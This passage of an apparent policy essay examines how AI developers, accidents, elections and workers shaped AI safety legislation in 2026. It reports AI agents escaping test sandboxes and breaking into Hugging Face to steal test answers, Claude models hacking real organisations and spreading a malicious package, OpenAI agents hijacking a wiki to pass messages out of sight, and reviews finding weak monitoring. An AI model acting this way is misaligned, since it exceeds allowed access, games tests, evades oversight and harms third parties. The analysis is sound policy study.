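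A fixed compliance cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. In a hypothetical case where testing and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. But the smaller company pays only if the law covers it, so the argument depends on the threshold. Sacks had made this point more carefully in October about the leaked draft, which he said would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier, a tenth of California's figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

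Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has his own interest in what start-ups have to pay. He is probably right that a fixed threshold will catch more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless someone updates it. But a low threshold isn't necessarily a trick to hurt small companies. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

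Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability to discipline developers, without any system of approvals. Dickinson (2026) makes a scholarly case for this view in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that laws written for one technology tend to entrench established firms, because those firms are the best organised to shape them, and that general law on fraud, injury and contracts can deal with most new harms. The point about entrenchment applies Olson's logic to new rules. It is a good reason to check who wrote a clause, but a weaker reason to have no rule at all, because a lawsuit for damages usually comes after somebody has been hurt, and the developers' proposals are about disasters that no company could pay for.

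### Testing the explanations

There are at least four explanations for a developer's request for stricter rules, and each predicts something different about the timing or the text.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern about the danger | The developer asks for duties that are costly to itself, without waiting for an accident or political pressure |
| Response to an accident | The request follows soon afterwards and covers roughly what went wrong |
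| Burdens that fall harder on rivals | The duties have high fixed costs or match what the developer already does, and they reach competitors |
| Federal duties traded for pre-emption | The duties are no heavier than those states impose or are about to, and the same text displaces state law |

OpenAI's request fits the accident explanation very closely. It came within a month, and its definition of a serious incident almost describes the break-in. The request doesn't look like an attack on small competitors, since SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large developers. It also doesn't look like a trade for pre-emption, because OpenAI was asking for a stronger state law. Sincere concern is harder to rule out. An accident can frighten the people responsible, and a company both frightened and worried about its reputation would probably write the same request.

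Anthropic's October draft fits the trade for pre-emption best. It replaced three state laws, including one that Anthropic considers the country's strongest, with a system in which evaluators could certify themselves. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would fail to enforce them against everyone. That fear would be understandable, since the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June. But fear of arbitrary officials explains the court's role, not the evaluators' self-certification.

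Some evidence also counts against the trade explanation. By Amodei's account, Anthropic spent much of 2025 and 2026 fighting federal attempts to pre-empt state laws, and it dropped the broad wording within days of the leak. If its next text keeps the federal duties and leaves stricter state laws alone, this explanation will look much weaker.

The November outline is better evidence of sincere concern, because it would let the government stop Anthropic from training or using a model, even inside the company. Amodei also says the company has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. The timing of the outline is less convincing, because it followed a summer of break-ins and an election that gave the Democrats control of Congress from January. Anthropic could therefore expect new rules whatever it did, which gave it good reason to write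 the first draft.

The June framework came before the break-ins and the election, and Amodei says nobody pressed Anthropic to go beyond transparency rules. But Obernolte and Trahan released a draft with compulsory audits the same month. Anthropic may have been the first large developer to support mandatory testing that could block a release, but it didn't bring the idea of audits to Congress on its own.

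Rivalry is the hardest explanation to test. If safety rules reliably protected large developers from competition, they should support those rules, but mostly they haven't. OpenAI opposed SB 53. A Massachusetts bill would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to look for catastrophic risks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with other technology giants about the bill. This counts against the idea that large developers are jointly keeping out small ones.

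The rules may still favour Anthropic in particular. The company already has embedded evaluators and waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve later ones, so a law requiring these practices would cost it less than it would cost its competitors. Amodei openly says he wants to pull other companies towards Anthropic's practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". A developer would want this whether it sincerely thought the practices necessary or only wanted to raise its competitors' costs, so the texts don't show which motive Anthropic has.

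### Stricter rules on the developers' subjects

Some AI developers sometimes use their influence to keep safety rules weak, but developers also disagree with one another in public, which is useful to legislators. When the other companies tell Massachusetts senators that frequent outside evaluations are impractical, for example, Anthropic can describe what it's like to have evaluators on site.

But the disagreement covers few subjects. OpenAI's request was about models that break into other organisations. The October draft let the government block a model over biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control, and the November outline concentrates on the same dangers. Some of these could kill a great many people, so it makes sense to give them priority. However, neither company's proposals deal with biased hiring systems or lost jobs, and none of Amodei's five principles says who should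 pay when a model causes harm. Colorado dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in the same year, and no developer seems to have asked for it back.

States can take up jobs and discrimination without a developer's help. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has required employers to say in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved. It isn't clear that Anthropic's draft would have affected that law, and the draft left civil-rights laws in place. Nothing suggests that a developer got either subject removed, so this doesn't look like agenda blocking. These subjects are more likely to be crowded out, because a legislature has time for only a few AI bills, and those that arrive with a worked-out text and a developer's support have a head start.

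Developers' power over the agenda also hasn't given them much power over the law. In September 2026, Amodei called for governments to help slow the industry down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. The calls met what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes as political intransigence in Washington. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. This is evidence against the view that developers get whatever they ask for, but it is weak evidence, because stricter rules need Congress to act, while leniency often needs it only to do nothing.

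The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a better test. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy interviewed by Stanton, expects Democrats to focus on national security and on AI that can break into banks and governments, with some hope for a data privacy law. Apart from privacy, these priorities are close to the developers' own. The break-ins could explain the overlap as easily as the lobbying does.

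## When do the public, workers or accidents put a rule back on the agenda?

Accidents, public anger and elections all happened in 2026. If developers controlled which AI safety rules are reconsidered, these events should have had very little effect on the choice. The accidents are the most useful test because no developer wanted them.

### Most of the facts came from developers

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They were trying to steal the answers to their test.

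Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told to attack invented companies and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Meta disclosed a similar case within days, and Google did so in September.

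People in Kingston knew about the coal ash without being told by the power company. But the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed that anyone had broken in. Without the disclosure, lawmakers might have had no public event to respond to.

The company that discloses an accident also gets to explain it first. Anthropic's July account mostly blamed the way people had set up the tests, calling its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A lawmaker who accepts that explanation will want rules about test environments, while one who doesn't may want rules about the models themselves. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, and its reassessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the models' behaviour misaligned after all. Members of Congress had introduced their first bill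 in response to the break-ins well before that.

Developers don't always control which facts become public. In September, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has also admitted that OpenAI failed to report a separate escape in May, although the AI Act required it to.

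### A bill that might not cover its own accident

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

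*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill lets the department intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer didn't intend. The bill may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, even though the break-in sounds like such a scenario. The bill counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began in a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

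Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors probably had most of the text already and used the accident to launch it, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. The exemption for testing has a good purpose, because testers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving and a duty to report every case would overwhelm the department with paperwork. But the bill could exempt incidents that stay inside a test without exempting those that reach a real company.

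OpenAI's request to extend California's SB 53 to models in training or evaluation fits the accident much better than the House bill does. That isn't surprising, since OpenAI knew exactly what had happened.

The break-ins also led to other demands:

| Where | What people wanted after the break-ins | Who asked | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House | Power to shut models down | Lieu and Moran | In committee |
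| US House | Containment rules in the FRONTIER Act | Representative Suhas Subramanyam | No revised bill text |
| California | SB 53 extended to models in training | OpenAI | Amendment unlikely before 2027 |
| European Commission | Enforcement of existing duties | Members of the European Parliament, think tanks and AI experts | Formal investigations in preparation |
| European Parliament | New rules on liability for harm | Several members | Commission defends its decision to withdraw them |

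None of these had changed a binding rule. But the break-ins gave Subramanyam a reason to ask for an addition to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). They didn't prompt the act itself, which came from a draft published in June, though its sponsors introduced it on the same day as the kill switch bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

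### Europe chose to enforce the rules it had

Members of the European Parliament and Commission officials seem to have learned of the break-ins in different ways. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, complained about OpenAI's case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both statements could be true, since the companies briefed the Commission privately. If so, the officials who enforce the Act knew about the accident before the politicians who might want to change it.

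The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, a date set long before the break-ins. Later that month it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It would probably have sent some requests that summer even without the break-ins.

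The break-ins better explain what followed. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One of the office's topics was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

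None of this reopened the Act. When reporters asked in September about Anthropic's call to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission holds that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Some lawyers doubt this. The Act exempts research, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act works like a product law, with duties built around putting something on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never on the market.

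If the sceptics are right, the Act has a gap that only an amendment can close. But a Commission that wants to fine OpenAI under the existing text has a good reason not to propose clearer wording, because that would suggest the current Act doesn't cover testing. Enforcement is also much quicker than legislation and may be the right choice for these two companies, but it postpones the question of whether the rule is adequate, possibly until a court decides it.

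The AI Office also has limited staff. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when the new powers began. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office to monitor AI companies. Five members of Parliament had warned in May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure, that the office's resources didn't match its tasks.

### The argument over who pays

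The accidents also intensified an older debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people get compensation when an AI system harmed them, and then withdrew it.

In October, several members of Parliament called for the directive's return. Benifei argued that a fine punishes a company without compensating its victims, who still have to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. That is difficult when an AI system made the decision. The Commission replied that it had supported the directive but saw no prospect of an agreement because national governments were very reluctant. It added that the AI Act and newer rules on defective products already cover part of the problem. *European Parliament Divided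 on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports both sides.

Parliament's demand and the Commission's refusal are both on record, and anyone can argue with the reason given, so this is not agenda blocking in the Springdale sense. The refusal still matters, because Parliament normally can't propose a law itself. The question may return, since even the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

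### A new ban in a bill meant to lighten the law

Public anger had a clearer result on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The AI omnibus that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not ban them. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, caused an international outcry by producing sexualised images of real people at users' request. On 7 May, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a text that weakened and postponed duties for industry but also banned AI tools for making sexualised deepfakes (Köver 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*).

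The Commission's annual review of the banned practices identified the same gap, but it came out on 20 May, almost two weeks after the negotiators had agreed to close it. The Act has a procedure for finding missing bans, but politicians acted first because they happened to be negotiating a suitable bill already.

The omnibus was unusually well suited to carrying the ban. It had to become law before August, when the first high-risk duties were due to start, so anything attached to it would also pass quickly. The harm was easy to picture, the victims were identifiable, and a company would have found the practice hard to defend in public. Members of Parliament who were voting to relax the Act could also show that they had protected people. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced the simplification measures and the ban together.

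People who worry about AI in hiring had few of these advantages. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether software was responsible, and there is no picture to show on the news. The omnibus postponed the duties on hiring systems by 16 months, and the anger about fake nudes didn't prevent that. In this case, public pressure added an issue to the bill but didn't remove any that were already there.

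### What the midterms changed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, by the news site Transformer, judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and groups in favour of safety rules had done well. It concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

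This is a poor return on the industry's money, but it doesn't show that voters rejected the industry's candidates because of AI. The groups had avoided most of the contested general-election races, and the candidates they supported could have lost for the same reasons as others in their party.

The election will probably affect the agenda mainly by changing who decides which bills get a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. Lieu will join those leaders in January, as House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House. He wants Congress to pass the kill switch bill before then, and he is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

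Proposals for federal pre-emption of state laws have already begun to change. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, about two weeks after the election, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would displace weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. No bill text has followed, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Democrats' win may have encouraged Trahan to ask for more, but so may the October criticism of Anthropic's draft, which also displaced state laws.

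An election also doesn't decide the subject of the next bill. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. But the bills that Lieu and Trahan have ready are about catastrophic failures and the testing of advanced models, and contain little about jobs. Their subjects may be more urgent than the campaign issues, and the break-ins showed that the danger is real.

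### Workers who are subject to AI

Unions should be better at reopening rules than most groups, since they have members, staff and money. But in the revisions of 2025 and 2026, they appear mostly to have criticised changes that others started. Unions objected to the federal draft of June 2026, and the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour objected to how the Commission was using the omnibus. Both objections were attempts to keep a rule from becoming weaker. Organised labour has sometimes had to sue to get a question reopened, as with OSHA's formaldehyde rule.

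Rules with large effects on workers are often in bills about something else. For example, a clause in the EU's data-protection bill would let companies refuse people's requests for their own data if those people abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Suppose a delivery company's software dismisses a driver, who then asks for the data behind the decision to contest it. The company could call that an abuse because the driver's main purpose is to get the job back. The company would have to prove it, but the driver might lose months in the argument. A union that followed only the AI Act would miss this change.

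Unlike consumer groups, unions can also bargain with an employer over how it uses AI. A contract may be quicker to get than an amendment and can deal with the particular system in the workplace, but it doesn't help people without a union, including most job applicants. A list of reopened rules will also understate what unions have achieved, because it leaves out these contracts.

### Workers who build AI

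Employees of AI companies are in a different position because they know what happens inside the companies and journalists want to talk to them. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

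Jacob Coxon then left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Amodei took up the idea of pacing AI in September, and within days the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to do it. It is hard to tell how much the employees influenced this. Amodei might have written his essay without their letter, and the break-ins had caused widespread alarm. Von der Leyen also described a meeting with the companies, so the people who had raised the question might not be included.

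People can argue in an open letter that AI development is too fast, but employees often need to reveal something specific to get a particular rule reopened. California's SB 53 was meant to protect employees who do this. San Francisco Public Press found that changes made shortly before the law passed in September 2025 narrowed the definition of a whistleblower so much that it excludes most people who work for AI companies. The protection also covers only four kinds of safety incident, and three of them require that someone has already been injured or killed.

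An employee who had reported the Hugging Face break-in to the state before OpenAI announced it might well have had no protection under those three categories, because nobody was hurt. The fourth category covers predictions of a catastrophe, and to be protected under it the employee would have had to be right.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the late changes also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and exempted risk assessments of models used inside a company from public disclosure. The state gets only confidential summaries of those assessments. That matters because some of the models in the 2026 break-ins were internal. Europe's AI Office has its own whistleblower tool, which could bring officials information that developers don't volunteer.

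### Do thousands of letters change a rule?

Most people have no union or inside knowledge, but they can sign a form letter. Steven Balla and colleagues (2020) identified 1,049 batches of form letters about 22 EPA rules. The EPA was more likely to refer to the detailed comments that organisations wrote themselves, and its changes matched those comments more closely than they matched the form letters.

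Judge-Lord argues in *Policy Influence* that this is the wrong comparison. If the Sierra Club, an environmental group, has its lawyers write a technical comment while its digital team collects thousands of signatures, both belong to one campaign. Even if the agency never mentions the signatures, they may give the lawyers' arguments more weight. Judge-Lord therefore grouped commenters into coalitions and, for a random sample of rules, coded whether each coalition got what it wanted.

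Even on this fairer comparison, there was little evidence that mass campaigns directly made a coalition more successful, though there was some sign of an indirect effect. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when advocacy groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more members of Congress behind them did better. But those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest coalitions ran most of the campaigns. So a campaign for a stricter rule could attract legislators who help its opponents.

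These results don't prove that campaigns are useless, because groups choose when to run them. If a group asks for signatures mainly when it expects to lose, its campaigns could help even if it usually loses. Judge-Lord accepts that such choices may hide an effect.

The law gives agencies a reason to discount how many letters they receive. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, responding to several campaigns, wrote that a rough count of letters might show how interested the public was, but that it had to base its decision on the facts and the law. A legislator, by contrast, can vote for a ban simply because constituents are angry, so public pressure should work better on AI statutes than on the technical rules that agencies write under them.

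### Why attention fades before the drafting

A break-in or a scandal brings in people who had no reason to take part before. People don't need to understand machine learning to object when a company's model breaks into somebody else's computers. Attention also makes it safer for politicians to act. Judge-Lord cites the political scientist Rachel Potter's argument that mass campaigns can help an agency's leaders pursue a policy that has powerful opponents. After the break-ins, a Democrat and a Republican sponsored the kill switch bill together. In the European Parliament, Greens and Socialists called for stricter rules, and so did Axel Voss, a German conservative, who proposed compulsory tests before AI systems enter the market.

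Once a rule is on the agenda, writing it takes different skills. If the kill switch bill passed, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, so someone would have to decide how to count failed training runs or a model built on top of an older one. People who were shocked by the Hugging Face break-in probably have no opinion on that, but OpenAI certainly does, and it has records of what its own training cost.

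The political scientist James Q. Wilson saw a similar danger for agencies created in response to a public campaign. He wrote that the movement behind such an agency may lose interest, "leaving it to confront a hostile interest group alone and unprotected". Newspapers did little to keep people involved in the EPA's air pollution rules, since they published few articles about them, mostly after the comment period.

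For AI, this is partly a forecast. Public attention hadn't faded by December 2026, and no US agency had started writing rules in response to the break-ins. The clearest sign so far comes from Europe, where the accidents made headlines in July and members of several parties demanded changes. By December, the most important question was whether the research exemption covers a model that escapes during a test. The AI Office and the two companies were working on that through formal requests and replies, and few of the people alarmed in July would know the exemption exists.

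## What does a one-sided agenda do to oversight, and what could correct it?

An authority can treat every request fairly and still weaken a rule if nearly all the requests come from companies that want relief from it. Officials might make many small amendments without noticing how much they have removed in total. They might never look at gaps that don't hurt companies, or might judge a rule on facts that companies chose to release. The AI cases offer some evidence of each problem, although much of the harm to oversight is still inferred.

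### Small changes that nobody adds up

The EU's AI omnibus shows how separate provisions can combine. There was a good reason to postpone the high-risk duties, and another to exempt most systems already on sale, since redesigning an old product is expensive. But together these provisions may permanently exempt a hiring tool launched in early 2027. An official who assessed only one provision could miss this combined effect.

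Suppose a rule covers 1,000 AI systems, and five successive amendments each exempt a tenth of the systems it still covers. The rule then covers about 590. No amendment exempted more than 100 systems, so an authority that reviewed each amendment separately might call all five minor.

The EU softened its wording, New York lowered its fine, and Colorado repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The effect on safety is still unknown, because legislators changed these laws before they applied and nobody can compare the harm before and after. The EU has also amended the AI Act only once, and that amendment added a ban. It is reasonable to worry about a long series of small cuts to AI rules, like the EPA's five changes to its fluoroalkenes test rule, but there is no such pattern yet.

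### Gaps that cost companies nothing

A company will complain about a pointless form it has to file, but it has no such reason to complain about a missing rule. One example is how developers use AI inside their own companies. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised the company for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied that the framework was necessary for flexibility, according to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). California's yearly review of SB 53 won't settle this argument, because it covers only the law's definitions of models and companies.

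Outsiders can examine how developers use AI internally if the developers let them. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot is evidence that such a check is possible, but the four companies took part voluntarily, and it doesn't oblige any company to accept another.

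Developers have since raised the subject themselves, in OpenAI's request to California and Amodei's November outline. Both came after the summer's break-ins, so this gap apparently reached the agenda only after accidents had made it a problem for the developers too.

No comparable accident has drawn attention to people's gradual loss of skills. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) discuss "deskilling", which includes the decline in critical thinking that can result from relying too much on AI. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 papers concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. Technical documents from seven large American and Chinese developers also contained little about these threats.

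Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies concentrate on risks that the law already covers, and that academic researchers tend to follow the companies. If so, a gap in the rules can persist partly because it discourages the research that would justify filling it. But they admit that this explanation relies heavily on their perception, and they also offer a more innocent one: a harmful image is much easier to detect than a gradual loss of skill. Their keyword search would have missed research in medical or education journals, and a shortage of papers doesn't prove that regulators ignored the subject.

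Suppose trainee accountants let an AI system check every set of accounts. After three years, they may be unable to spot an error themselves. The firm has saved money, broken no rule, and had no single incident to report. A review based on complaints and incident reports would probably find nothing wrong.

### What the public version left out

A legislator deciding whether AI developers need stricter rules would want to know how dangerous their current models are. Much of the evidence is in risk reports that the developers write about themselves. METR has seen private versions of some of Anthropic's reports, so it can compare them with what the public can read.

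*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

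Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers with only the public version can't confirm this and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing weak monitoring could help people exploit it. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact METR's review, but made no redactions. If METR is right, legislators who relied on the public version would still have got too favourable a picture of the safeguards.

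In the August report, Anthropic also told the public that AI was speeding up its own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe that number accurately, but a legislator would probably find the second more alarming. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

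METR (2026) had been similarly critical of Anthropic's February report in a review published in May. It agreed with the company that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR's agreement rested partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

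So a developer's public account can omit evidence that would change an expert's assessment. Legislators may have written or kept a weaker rule as a result, but this is an inference, and nobody seems to have documented a case. Anthropic also discloses more than it has to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists its admissions, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A developer that published less would have given critics less evidence, which is a reason to require disclosure from every large developer.

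### Review clauses with criteria fixed in advance

Legislators can write a review clause that specifies the questions an authority must answer and the evidence that would justify a change, as well as the date of the review. For example, if three harmful events fall outside the current definition of "serious incident", the clause might require the authority to propose a broader definition or explain publicly why it hasn't, even if no company has complained.

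The evidence for such clauses is mixed. The EU's annual review identified the lack of a ban on nudification apps, but only after negotiators had agreed to add one. In the United States, compulsory reviews led to almost none of the revisions that Wagner and colleagues studied.

These reviews also take a lot of work. The Commission sorted thousands of responses and incidents for its first assessment, then recommended waiting in most areas. Criteria chosen too early can commit officials to questions that no longer matter, so the clause should let them add new criteria.

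One weakness in the EU's clause would be easy to fix. The clause sets a fixed date for the 2028 report, but if it had made the report due two years after the high-risk duties began, the omnibus would have delayed both.

### Asking what is too weak

Officials can also ask better questions when they call for evidence. In its 2025 request, the US government asked which rules held AI back. It could also have asked which harms no rule covers, and let people describe a harm without citing a regulation. That would have made a reply like EPIC's easier to use.

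People do answer this kind of question, as some did in the consultation for the EU's annual review. But companies sent far more responses to that consultation than civil society organisations did, so asking a balanced question doesn't guarantee balanced replies. There is also no good evidence that asking it leads to stricter rules.

Adding a question takes very little effort, although officials would have more to read. It would take more effort to find people who are unlikely to respond, such as job applicants who don't know that software rejected them. Officials might have to pay for interviews or a survey.

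### Publishing who met whom

A public log of meetings lets outsiders see who had access to officials and when. The most useful log would start before officials draft a proposal and would include phone calls. It would also include any wording that a company supplied, since names and dates alone don't show what anyone asked for.

Researchers such as Haeder and Yackee in Washington and Kergueno and colleagues in Brussels have already learned a good deal from less complete logs. The evidence that logs make influence more equal is much weaker. The White House budget office had been logging meetings for over a decade before the period Haeder and Yackee studied, and rules still changed more when industry met officials alone.

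Logging takes little effort, but it can push conversations into channels that the log doesn't cover, such as the fact-finding meetings that EU officials don't have to publish. A log would therefore need few exceptions and some penalty for leaving a contact out.

### Petitions with a deadline for the reply

An agency that never answers a petition can keep a question closed without giving a reason. Reeve Bull, a specialist in administrative law, proposed in 2015 that agencies organise retrospective reviews around petitions. Outsiders would propose changes to existing rules and supply evidence, and agencies would have to respond. Livermore and Revesz proposed that the White House office that reviews new rules should also examine agencies' inaction, using petitions to identify it. They wanted a failure to regulate to get some of the scrutiny that a new regulation gets.

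Bull's proposal makes good use of what people outside government know, but it favors petitioners with data, who will often be companies. Livermore and Revesz's proposal would depend on the White House, and an administration that mainly wants to remove rules probably wouldn't press an agency to reconsider a refusal to add one.

A deadline for answering petitions would help with either proposal. If the agencies in Walters's sample had answered every petition and granted the same share as before, successes would have risen from about 12 to 27 for public interest groups and from about 45 to 71 for business. Business would still have won more often, but public interest groups would have gained proportionally more.

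To meet the deadline, agencies might refuse more petitions. Even so, a written refusal gives the petitioner something to challenge in court, and a missed deadline is easy to prove. Environmental groups seem to have benefited from this in the EPA's air pollution rules. But agencies would need more staff to answer on time. Petitions can't change a statute, so this remedy would help more with revising the rules that agencies write under AI laws than with revising the laws themselves.

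### A paid advocate for the public

Many US states fund an office to represent consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. A government could create a similar office for AI, with lawyers and technical staff to answer calls for evidence, file petitions and attend meetings that would otherwise include only companies.

This directly addresses Olson's problem. Nobody in the earlier example would fund the $1 million campaign alone, but if the government paid for it with taxes, it would cost each of the million people a dollar.

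The evidence from the older fields is indirect. The contrast between the FCC's rules and the EPA's chemical-testing rules suggests that it matters whether an opponent takes part, but the two agencies differed in other ways, and neither case involved a publicly funded advocate. No government appears to have tried one for AI.

The office would also have to decide what the public wants. A patient might want a hospital to adopt a diagnostic system quickly, while a nurse might want more testing first. Politicians could cut the office's budget if its work became inconvenient. Grants to existing unions and campaign groups would bring in a wider range of views, but if the government chose the recipients, it might favour groups that agree with it. Developers shouldn't choose the recipients, since they could limit funding to groups that share their priorities.

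### Independent evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can look for undisclosed facts, whereas other remedies mostly depend on facts that someone has already disclosed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a six-person METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Amodei has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work alongside a bank's staff.

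Outside review has already helped to uncover an incident. Anthropic says it found the fourth of its models' break-ins because staff collecting transcripts for METR noticed a set that their first search had missed. Without the request for transcripts, Anthropic might not have found the case. The company went on to search about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

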